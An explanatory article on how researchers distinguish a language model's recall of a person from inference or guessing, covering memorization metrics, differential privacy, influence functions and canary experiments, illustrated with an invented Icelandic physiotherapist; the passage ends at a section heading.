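# How to tell whether a language model remembers a person or infers facts about them

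## Where a model's statements about a person come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about job applicants, landlords, politicians and sometimes themselves. Many of the answers are correct, but it is much harder to tell where a correct answer came from than whether it is correct. The source matters in practice. If training stored a private person's address in the model, the company that trained it has something to remove, but if the model worked out the address from a letter that the user pasted in, deleting that person's information from the training data would not prevent the answer.

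### Weights and context

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model passages of text, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, general knowledge and some facts about particular people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts language models with search engines, which keep an index of documents and can drop an entry on request. A language model stores information implicitly across many parameters, with no link back to the page that supplied it.

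The context is everything the model receives when the user asks a question: the question itself, any document the user has pasted in, instructions from the company, and search results. It affects the answer but doesn't change the model's weights.

Models combine facts given in the prompt far more reliably than facts stored in their weights. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that chain facts together, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts, under made-up names so that stored knowledge could not help, the models combined two of them correctly every time. When the facts had to come from the weights, the models were right 37 to 64% of the time, although the researchers had first checked that each model could state each fact on its own.

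### One home town, four sources

Take an invented physiotherapist, Alda Ketilsdóttir, who grew up in Reykjavík. Somebody asks an assistant for her home town, and the answer is "Reykjavík".

The model's statement about Alda could be recall, meaning that the model learned the fact from training data about her and stored it in its weights. For example, a handball club may have posted player profiles that ended up in the training data. The model could then produce the fact from her name alone. It would still be recall if the model didn't repeat the club's wording. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a man's phone number that is stated in training text and that a model later includes in a different sentence, about having called him yesterday. The model still reveals the link between the man and his number, even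 though its sentence doesn't match the training text.

Suppose instead that the training data never included a page about Alda, but the user has pasted in a letter of hers. The letter doesn't name a town, but it mentions walking to school past Hallgrímskirkja and feeding the ducks on Tjörnin, a church and a pond in Reykjavík. A model that connects her to Reykjavík is inferring this from the letter and its general knowledge of the city, so it doesn't need to have learned anything about her in training.

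If the letter is also removed, a model can still guess from the name. A surname ending in "-dóttir" points to Iceland, and more than a third of Iceland's people live in Reykjavík, so the capital is the best guess for anyone with such a name. For Alda, that guess happens to be right. Models are good at this kind of inference. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) covers predicting nationality from a name alone, and cites earlier work in which language models clearly beat purpose-built neural networks because of what they had learned in pretraining. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) attributes the limit on such predictions to the limited information in the name itself. Even in a careful study, guesses can be mistaken for knowledge. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) found that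 an older model correctly completed facts that were missing from its training text in the language of the question. Transfer from other languages, their initial assumption, explained only a fraction of these facts, and some of the others could be guessed from the name.

How well a model can guess a fact about a person depends on the fact. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested four models on 1,000 questions about users' preferences, such as what style of multi-course dining a user enjoys, without giving the models any conversation history. None of the four reached 3% accuracy.

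A model asked for the title of Alda's master's thesis may well invent one. Training stored nothing about her thesis, the context does not mention it, and no title is common enough among physiotherapists to be a sensible guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows the same behavior with a real researcher, Adam Kalai. Three popular models answered a question about his dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. An invented home town would be just as baseless, but it would sometimes be correct because there are so few towns to choose from.

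A model can produce "Reykjavík" by recall, inference or guessing, and the word is the same in each case. Even a long word-for-word match is weaker evidence of recall than one might expect. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model still completed exactly after the researchers had filtered the matching sequences out of its training data. In one of them, the completion is a slide title with the presenter's name and a date, all of which were already in the prompt.

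*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts claims in a similar way. It gives a model three facts about a user and later asks it to label its own claims as grounded in those facts, reasonably inferred, inferred from a stereotype, or fabricated. It has no label for recall because only the three facts count as evidence, but a test of what a model has stored about Alda needs one.

### Mixed cases

A model can use training data about a person to infer facts that no document in that data states. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) imagine a woman called Mary. The training text says that she grew up in France, attended French schools and wrote books in French, but it never gives her native language. A model that answers "French" has inferred this and could be wrong. Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalization and distinguish it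 from entailment, where the new fact must be true if the old ones are. As with recall, the answer would lose its basis if the documents about Mary were deleted from the training data, but none of them contains a statement of her native language that someone could find or erase.

A model that has learned such facts can't always combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on made-up facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact perfectly. When asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, they did well if they could write out the steps but no better than chance if they had to answer at once. They succeeded without written steps when both facts were in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also often combine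 one newly taught fact with one from their original training, which fits the partial success that Detkov and colleagues found with real-world facts. If one page names Alda's sister and another gives the sister's childhood home, a model trained on both may or may not be able to infer Alda's home town, depending on the model, how it learned the two facts and whether it reasons in writing.

Researchers can separate recall from reasoning by controlling what a model is trained on. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, none of which can be inferred from the others.

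Text in the context can also trigger recall. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short passages that contained a famous name but no information about the person's work. One example was a passage about the person joining a community choir. They told the models to label only what the text stated or clearly implied. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, still assigned the celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the passage had a made-up name. Of the labels that had no support in the text, 98.6% were true of the famous namesake, so checking them against an encyclopaedia would have caught almost none. Wang and Song therefore describe such labels as "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Enough detail about an unnamed person, or even a writing style, might also trigger recall.

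### Context that the user does not see

So far, the tester has known what is in the model's context, but users of consumer chat products often don't. Say Alda asks an assistant where she is from and it answers "Reykjavík". The product may have estimated her location from her internet connection and added it to the context, but she could easily conclude that she was in the model's training data.

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web without being asked and may use a user's IP address to estimate their country, state or city. In November 2024 the software developer Simon Willison typed only "weather" and got the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California.

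Saved notes are a larger source of information about a person. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and may use the name on the account, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A "Sources" list under the reply shows some of this but may leave out factors that shaped the answer. Anthropic extended memory across conversations to all Claude users in March 2026, and it is on by default, according to Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*.

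Companies use "memory" as a product name for stored text that the software places in the context, not for recall from the weights. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses the word in the same sense.

Private chats only partly prevent a model from using stored information about the user. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat can still use memories and custom instructions unless the user picks the "Unpersonalized" setting before the first message. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that incognito chats skip Claude's memory but can still access profile information and personal preferences. Anyone testing for recall has to switch off search and personalization, and should avoid using the account of the person in question.

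### How researchers measure the difference

Since the output word gives so little away, many tests look at token probability, the number that the model assigned to a word before picking it. A model that gives "Reykjavík" a probability of 0.40 after "Alda Ketilsdóttir grew up in" looks as if it has stored something about her. Staufer's method checks how much of that figure belongs to her and how much to her name. It first asks how far the probability rises when "Alda Ketilsdóttir" replaces a generic "This person", then subtracts a weighted average of the rise for people with similar names, working in logarithms:

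score = log-gain for Alda − α × average log-gain for similar names

Here α sets how heavily the similar names count. Suppose "This person" yields 0.001, and set α to 1. Alda's gain is ln(0.40 / 0.001), or about 5.99. If other Icelandic names yield 0.38, their gain is 5.94 and her score is only 0.05, because her surname accounts for almost all of her gain. If the other names yield only 0.05, their gain is 3.91 and she scores 2.08, which is some evidence that the model has a fact about Alda in particular.

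A test based on such scores will make mistakes. Its false positive rate is the share of people absent from the training data whom it wrongly labels as present or memorized. If a tester counted every correct home town as proof of recall, the test would wrongly label roughly a third of Icelanders absent from the training data as memorized, because the model would guess their home towns correctly.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a test's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen record from the training data higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0. Because AUC is an average over many records, a test with a fairly high AUC can still have a false positive rate too high to support a conclusion about one person.

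A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It can't reliably identify people whom the model has not stored, because a published cutoff can be earlier than the end of the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a reliable cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025. Information about a person who first appeared online in May 2025 could therefore be in the model's weights.

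Asking a model for its training cutoff does not help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three kinds of cutoff date for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the company gave January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the benchmark detected drops in knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the strict upper bound on the cutoff, since the weights rarely change afterwards. This bound applies only to recall, because web search can add later facts to the context.

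### Memorizing and associating

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was an early attempt to separate recall from inference for personal data. It called an email address memorized if a passage from the training data could prompt the model to produce it, and associated if someone without that data could get it with a prompt of their own, usually one containing the owner's name. Both terms mostly describe recall, but they differ in how much of the original text is needed to trigger it.

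Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which are small by current standards, on 3,238 people whose addresses appeared in the Enron emails, a public collection in the models' training data. They left out Enron's own addresses because those follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name, so anyone can guess them. The largest model produced 8.80% of the addresses when given the 200 tokens that came before each one in the original text. It produced almost none when given only a name, except when the prompt imitated an email header, where it produced 1.24%.

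Taken literally, the researchers' definition would count a lucky guess as association. So they ran the same prompt on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data, and the model got 0.19% right. It gave about 40 correct answers for people in the data and about six for people outside it, so guessing does not adequately explain most of the 40.

When the prompt included the domain, accuracy rose to 37%, but a simple rule for combining names and domains reached 47%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models were weak at association and so relatively safe. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up, reports extracting about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers from a model with 20 billion parameters. Neither set of percentages is of much use for judging a 2026 model, but the comparison with addresses that the tested model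 had never seen is more useful.

### Two questions for any piece of evidence

Would the model have said this without that person's data? And would it have said it without this text? For Alda's home town, the sources respond differently:

| Source of the answer | Remove Alda's records from training | Remove the text about her from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from her name | Support for the answer disappears | No effect |
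| Inference from her letter | No effect | Support disappears |
| Population guess | No effect | No effect |
| Invention | No effect | No effect |
| Recall triggered by clues in a text | Support disappears | Support disappears |

The table refers to support for an answer because the answer itself may not change. If every trace of Alda were removed from the training data, the model might still answer "Reykjavík", since it would guess that for anyone with her kind of name. A fair test has to compare probabilities, compare many people at once, or use a fact that can't be guessed from a name. The two questions also take very different amounts of work to answer. Anyone can delete a letter from a prompt and ask again, but directly testing the effect of a person's data requires training the model again without it.

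## Training models with and without a person's data

A tester can train two versions of a model, one with Alda's records in its training data and one without, and ask both the same question. Researchers call this comparison counterfactual because the second model's output shows what the first would have produced without those records. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, but the comparison still matters because most other tests for memorization are cheaper ways to estimate the same difference in output.

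### The definition

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an early formal version of this comparison for programs that assign labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. A training example's memorization score is the chance that the program labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the chance after training on the set without that example. Feldman would call a label memorized if the difference is larger than some fixed value, such as 0.5. Statisticians call this kind of comparison leave-one-out.

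Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea to running text:

mem(x) = average of M(f, x) over models f trained with x − average of M(f, x) over models f trained without x

Here x is a training record and M is any measure of how well a model does on it. Zhang and colleagues used the share of the record's tokens that the model predicted correctly, but M could also be the share of correct answers to a question about a person.

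Suppose the training data contains a short biography that names the handball club Alda played for. Models trained with the biography name the right club 80% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time. The biography accounts for the difference of 65 percentage points. The other 15 points come from guessing, since Iceland has a limited number of handball clubs.

An extraction test checks whether a model can reproduce something from its training data, without comparing it to a second model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) points out that this in effect assumes the second average is zero. That is reasonable for a long and complicated passage, which a model would hardly ever produce by chance, but for Alda's club it would mean attributing all 80 points to memory.

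### Four hundred small models

One pair of models is not enough to score a record, because two training runs differ by chance even on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that this noise hides the effect of a single document, so they trained 400 models on each of three collections of web text, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same models could be used to score every document. Even groups of 96 models ranked the documents in nearly the same order.

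Odd-looking text scored highest, including passages in capitals, flattened tables, and pages that mixed languages. News reports of particular events came next. A report about a Texas student suspended from school for a remark scored 0.28. Scores were about 0.04 for notices about stock options, which repeat one template with a different company and price each time. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

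These models had about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, so their scores mean little for a 2026 model, but the pattern is more useful. When a detail appears in only one document, as is usual for most private people, the model depends on that document for it.

Feldman's theory gives a reason why training would store such details. Many kinds of example appear only once in a dataset, and a learning program has no means of distinguishing an outlier from the first example of a kind that will appear again. The most accurate strategy is to memorize both. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of very unequal frequency, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a program that fails to fit them ends up about 7% worse than the best possible. The theorem is about labels, where memorizing one example helps with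 similar ones. Memorizing Alda's phone number helps to predict only that number, but a training program can't distinguish it from details that would help with other examples.

Zhang and colleagues also measured counterfactual influence, which uses the same subtraction but scores the models on a different text, x′, from the one added or removed. Alda's 65 points are an influence score too, because the tester scored answers to a question and not the wording of her biography. In the study, a training article about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on an almost identical article from another website by 12 percentage points. For most unseen texts, no single training document made a noticeable difference. Nearly all the strong influences involved shared wording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show influence between documents that share meaning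 but no wording, which a test about a person would need to detect.

### Limiting the difference in advance

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the difference stays small. A training procedure A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes E,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ E]

Practical versions add a small allowance for failure. The guarantee covers anything a user later does with the model, including asking it about handball. At ε = 0.5, adding Alda's biography could raise the chance that the model names the right club from 15% to at most about 25%. A rise to 80% would require an ε of at least 1.67, the natural logarithm of 80/15.

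Counterfactual memorization is an average measured for one record, whereas differential privacy bounds the worst case for every possible record by adding noise during training, which lowers accuracy. Feldman cites image classifiers whose accuracy dropped from 99.2% to 98% on one standard test and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder one. Feldman's argument implies that the loss should be greatest for groups that are rare in the data. Differential privacy can also undo much of the benefit of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays and clinical cases and found that differential privacy removed most of the gains. General-purpose models can still be trained this way, and in *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) present a differentially private member of Google's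 Gemma family.

The definition above protects a single record, but a person may have many. If ten pages mention Alda's club, the guarantee for all ten together is weaker, with an ε ten times as large. If ε is 0.5 for each page, it is 5 for all ten, which would permit almost any change in the answer.

### Counting memory in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide what a model has learned into generalization, meaning knowledge of how such data looks in general, and unintended memorization, meaning information about the particular dataset. A reference model stands in for general knowledge, and the unintended memorization of a text x comes out in bits:

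unintended memorization of x ≈ log₂ (larger of the two models' probabilities for x ÷ the reference model's probability for x)

If the reference model gives Alda's club a probability of 0.05 and the tested model gives it 0.40, the tested model holds log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3 bits about her club beyond general knowledge. If the tested model gives it less than 0.05, the result is zero bits. Morris and colleagues regard counterfactual memorization as a special case of this measure, in which the reference is another model of the same family.

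Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and increased the number of strings until the models could store no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they switched to real text and enlarged the dataset, memorization of individual texts declined. With enough carefully deduplicated data, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen. The researchers conclude that generalization explains all the successful extraction that remains in this setting.

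Despite this result, large models may still store some facts about individuals. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the several terabytes of text that such models train on. But a seven-digit Icelandic phone number takes only about 23 bits, which would fit in seven parameters. The conclusion concerns average passages in a cleaned collection, while personal details on the web are often unusual and duplicated. The measurement also depends on the reference model. In the experiments on text, its training data included the tested model's data, so a fact about Alda that both models had stored would count as general knowledge.

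### Removing one person can expose another

The with-and-without comparison treats the rest of the training data as a fixed background, which is only roughly true for personal data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopaedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on it. They then gave the model 25,000 snippets of unrelated web text and counted the addresses it produced.

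The first experiment used ten versions of the dataset, the smallest with a tenth of the addresses and the largest with all of them. The model trained on all the addresses produced more than seven times as many from that first tenth as the model trained on the first tenth alone, although those people's records were the same in both datasets. In 41 of 45 such comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, the model trained on the larger one leaked more.

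Removing some addresses from the training data also led the model to reveal others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had produced, fine-tuned again from the start and repeated the same prompts. New addresses appeared, and it took four rounds of this before no more did. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining always changes a model slightly, they trained five more models with nothing removed as a control. In every trial, the models with deletions revealed more new addresses than the controls did. The newly exposed addresses had already been fairly predictable to the original model, which suggests that it had been close to producing them.

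Names seem to explain a good part of this. In a related experiment, Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that the model did not produce soon after training on them but did produce after training on other text. When they removed the later passages that contained matching names and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. The model may have partly assembled some of the 177 from common names and domains, and a count of correct addresses can't separate that from recall. The experiments also covered only email addresses and only fine-tuning. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat a counterfactual score as a fixed property of one person's record, because how strongly a model memorizes Alda may depend on how many other Aldas are in the data.

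### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a commercial model hundreds of times to answer a question about one person is impractical. Even small experiments require many training runs. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) retrained a model with only 124 million parameters 50 times to check 50 short passages, and repeated all 50 runs for each random seed.

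Testing many things in the same run reduces the number of training runs needed. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a single model on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the data, and reproduced results from five earlier studies that had each used separate runs. This only works if the experiments do not affect one another, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found the interactions negligible. However, their experiments covered very different topics, such as arithmetic problems and planted trigger phrases. Removing a thousand people's data from one run would rely on the same assumption in a setting where Borkar and colleagues found that it fails.

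Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train only two models, each on a random half of a dataset, and subtract one model's log-probability for a sensitive detail from the other's. Anything the models learn from both halves cancels out. They combine this with a closed-book test. Each training prompt contains a clinical case, an invented patient number and a question about that patient's diagnosis. At test time they leave out the case and supply only the number, so the model can no longer work out the diagnosis from the text.

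Another of their experiments shows when a model stores an answer that it could also derive. Each invented job applicant had a portal number, which followed from six details in the applicant's file by a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost none of the numbers, but when it was too hard to learn, they associated each number with the applicant's name instead. The models were most likely to memorize rare details that nobody could predict from the rest of the record, and stopping training early did the least to prevent this for those details. The split-half method works well for averages over many records. For one person, its results are noisy, which is the problem that led Zhang and colleagues to train 400 models, and the method fails if the person has pages in both halves.

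### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and researchers began using them on neural networks in 2017. They approximate the weights that the model would have had without record x:

weights without x ≈ weights + (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on x

N is the number of training records. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the model's error on x. H, the Hessian, describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the current weights. Its inverse converts the gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The tester then asks the adjusted model the question.

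Lesci and colleagues list three conditions for the approximation to be accurate. The loss must be strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), the Hessian must be positive definite (so that the surface curves upwards in every direction), and training must have reached that lowest point. Language models typically meet none of these conditions, and the resulting estimates can be badly biased. Later variants need less computation, and researchers have applied them to large models. They can suggest which documents to look at, but even if Alda's biography had a high influence value, measuring its effect would still require retraining.

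### Using the order of the training data

Lesci and colleagues borrowed a method from economics, difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. A model sees its training data in batches, and some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way. A text that the model has not reached yet can serve as its own "before" measurement:

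effect of training on a batch = change in the model's score on the batch − change in its score on texts it never trains on

Suppose the average log-probability a model assigns to a batch of text rises by 0.4 between the checkpoint before it trains on the batch and a later one. Over the same period, the average for unseen texts rises by 0.1 because the model has become better at English generally. The estimated effect of training on the batch is the difference, 0.3.

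The calculation requires parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, its score would have changed by the same amount as that of the unseen texts. It also requires that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are plausible for large random batches, which is why the method gives averages for batches and not scores for individual records. But ten pages about Alda are not a random batch. If the model happened to improve at Icelandic names during that stretch of training, its score would improve more on her pages than on the average unseen text, and the method would wrongly count the difference as memorization.

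Difference-in-differences does have one advantage over retraining, because it measures memorization in the particular model whose checkpoints the tester has. An average over many retrained models shows only what models with a certain design and training recipe tend to memorize. The difference matters when a person complains about a released product, since another run of the same recipe might have stored other things.

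Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, whose developers published both the checkpoints and the order of the data. Larger models memorized more and kept it for longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect had faded for many batches and was strongest for those near the end. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, had reported that order made little difference. It counted passages that the model reproduced exactly, whereas Lesci and colleagues measured changes in probability. They think such differences in method explain the disagreement. Outsiders have neither the checkpoints nor the data order for the most widely used assistants.

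Tiwari and colleagues need only one finished model and a sample of text like its training data. They divide the probability of a passage's ending after its real beginning by its average probability after many unrelated beginnings. A high ratio means the ending is specific to that beginning. On their 50 passages, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then applied it to passages that the usual extraction criterion labels as memorized and found that 55 to 90% were consistent with common phrasing. A correlation of 0.71 is good enough for estimating such percentages, but the ratio could still be quite wrong about any one passage.

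### What deletion leaves behind

Even full retraining measures only the effect of the records the tester removed, which may be a small part of what the training data contains about the person.

In the filtering experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, and the retrained model still completed up to 40% of them. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They searched the original data for text similar to some of the passages the model still completed, and found near-duplicates every time. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this line of work in their shared run, where the model completed 74.4% of the test passages without having been trained on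 them verbatim.

Near-duplicates also distort the memorization score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, and others had four near-copies, each with one token changed. The records with near-copies scored about a third as high on counterfactual memorization (0.495 against 1.410), yet the models reproduced their answers about five times as closely. The scores were lower because each near-copy had an even chance of being in any model's training data, so about 94% of the models trained "without" such a record were still trained on at least one near-copy of it.

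A low score for Alda's biography could therefore mean that the model has stored nothing about her, or that her club, a local newspaper and a tournament site all published the same paragraph. Meeus and colleagues suggest measuring how much every training record influences the answer, not just how much a record influences itself. In their data, the most influential record for a unique text had on average nine times the influence of the second most influential, compared with 1.3 times for texts with near-copies. If several documents about Alda had similar influence, deleting one of them would probably change little.

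A tester can search for copies of the biography, but relevant documents about other people are harder to find. Her brother's wedding announcement may mention that the whole family played for the same club, and a former teammate's interview may describe "our goalkeeper, who is a physiotherapist now", without either page giving Alda's full name. If the tester deletes the biography and accuracy falls from 80% to 15%, some of the remaining 15 points could come from such pages rather than from guesswork. If deleting the wedding announcement and the interview as well lowers accuracy to 6%, then 9 of those 15 points depended on information about her in documents about other people.

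There is no obvious place to stop deleting. Removing every page about the club, and then every page about Icelandic handball, would take away the general knowledge that lets a model guess. Accuracy would drop further, but for reasons unrelated to Alda. The tester has to decide which documents count as hers before training starts, and the result holds only for that decision. Unlearning methods, which try to remove data from a finished model, require the same choice because they are usually judged against a model retrained without the chosen data. The problem is far smaller for invented people. The Hubble models come in pairs trained with and without inserted texts. Their developers could insert biographies they had made up, so they knew every document that mentioned the people in them.

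## Planting invented people in training data

Researchers put invented records, such as Hubble's biographies, into training data so they can look for them later in the trained model. They call such a record a canary, after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of gas.

### How a canary test works

The tester writes many records about invented people and fills in the details at random. The tester then randomly chooses which records go into the training data and how many copies of each to include. The rest stay out and serve as matched controls, since they differ from the planted records only by chance. After training, the tester asks the model the same questions about both groups.

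Suppose a tester invents 2,000 people, gives each a university, and adds the biographies of half of them to the training data. If the trained model names the right university for 70% of the people in that half and 4% of the others, planting the biographies accounts for 66 percentage points of the 70. The other 4 points come from guessing, perhaps based on names that suggest a country.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models to score individual documents, but this test needs only one training run, because the model's answers about the held-back people show how it would have answered about the planted people without their biographies. The result is an average, so if the model gives the right university for one planted person, the test can't show whether that answer was a lucky guess.

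### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. In a first demonstration, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the text to predict one character at a time. When they typed the sentence with only the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole collection word for word.

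A high probability does not by itself show that a model has memorized a sentence. Any decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if it has trained on the second phrase and not the first. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a planted secret with other secrets that they could have planted in the same sentence:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

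The rank is the secret's position when the tester sorts all candidates from most to least probable. In one example, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The planted number ranked first, and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits.

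A number that was not in the training data could land anywhere in the list, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of landing in the bottom half, where exposure is below 1. Each additional bit of exposure halves the probability of scoring that high by luck, so such a number has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exposure of 10 or more. In the example, the runner-up was 281265117, which differs from the planted number by one digit. The model assigned the planted number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

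Exposure measures a secret's rank, not how often the model will include it in an answer. A number can rank first among a billion and still be so improbable that the model hardly ever writes it. Exposure can therefore reveal memorization to developers that ordinary use would not. Google used it to test Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests text, which was trained on millions of users' emails. Carlini and colleagues also trained one model in two ways that gave nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. With one of them, they could extract a planted phrase that had nine copies in the training data.

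The formula is harder to apply to a real secret. A tester might measure the exposure of Alda's mobile number among all 10 million seven-digit numbers. Icelandic mobile numbers start with 6, 7 or 8, and a model that had learned only this might rank all such numbers in the top 3 million. Alda's number would then have an exposure of at least 1.7 bits even if the model had never seen it. To avoid this, the tester would have to compare her number only with others that are equally plausible for her, which is easy for random digits but not for a home town or an employer.

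### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Their eight main models form four pairs, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens of web pages). Only one model in each pair trained on the planted texts, which include book passages, test questions, biographies and chat logs.

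The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer of these options for the smaller collections. Before inserting the copies, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the texts, to keep the counts accurate. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents, as if it were another web page. The planted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and general performance did not suffer.

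Most of the biographies describe invented people, such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona. Each follows a template with one short sentence per fact: nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. The researchers chose names, birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality, so a model can infer some facts from others. Models not trained on the biographies could sometimes predict a person's nationality from the name.

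The models trained on planted texts also assigned higher probability to the held-back biographies than their untouched twins did, because they had learned the template. If a tester compared a model with its twin on Dora's biography alone, some of the difference would come from the template. Comparing planted with held-back people within the same model removes this effect.

### What the person asking already knows

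Wei and colleagues asked about each fact in several ways. In the easiest test, the prompt contained the whole biography except that fact. Harder versions supplied only the text before the fact, the name and nationality, or just the name. The model had to either write the answer or give it a higher probability than nine wrong answers (14 for email addresses).

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only 16 copies of a biography in its training data to recover close to 100% of the missing facts when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy was far lower when the prompt contained only the name. The researchers also planted the opening sentences of real cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the applicants. Recovery at 16 copies was again close to 100% when the prompt included the preceding text.

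Someone who asks an assistant about Alda may know little more than her name, so the lower accuracy is closer to what they would get. The higher figure applies to someone, such as an acquaintance or a data broker, who already has most of her profile and wants the last item. Guessing from the rest of the profile doesn't fully explain the higher figure, because prompts about held-back people contain the same kinds of clues.

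Some facts in a biography were also easier to recover than others. When given the name, the nationality and a list of options, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, even at high copy counts, although they were nearly perfect on most other facts. Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. The random identifier was easy to recover when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but when the prompt contained only a name, the models wrote a generic sentence instead. A tester who tried only the name would have concluded that the identifier was not in the weights. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their recovery rates as lower bounds on what the models have stored.

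### Copies, dilution and timing

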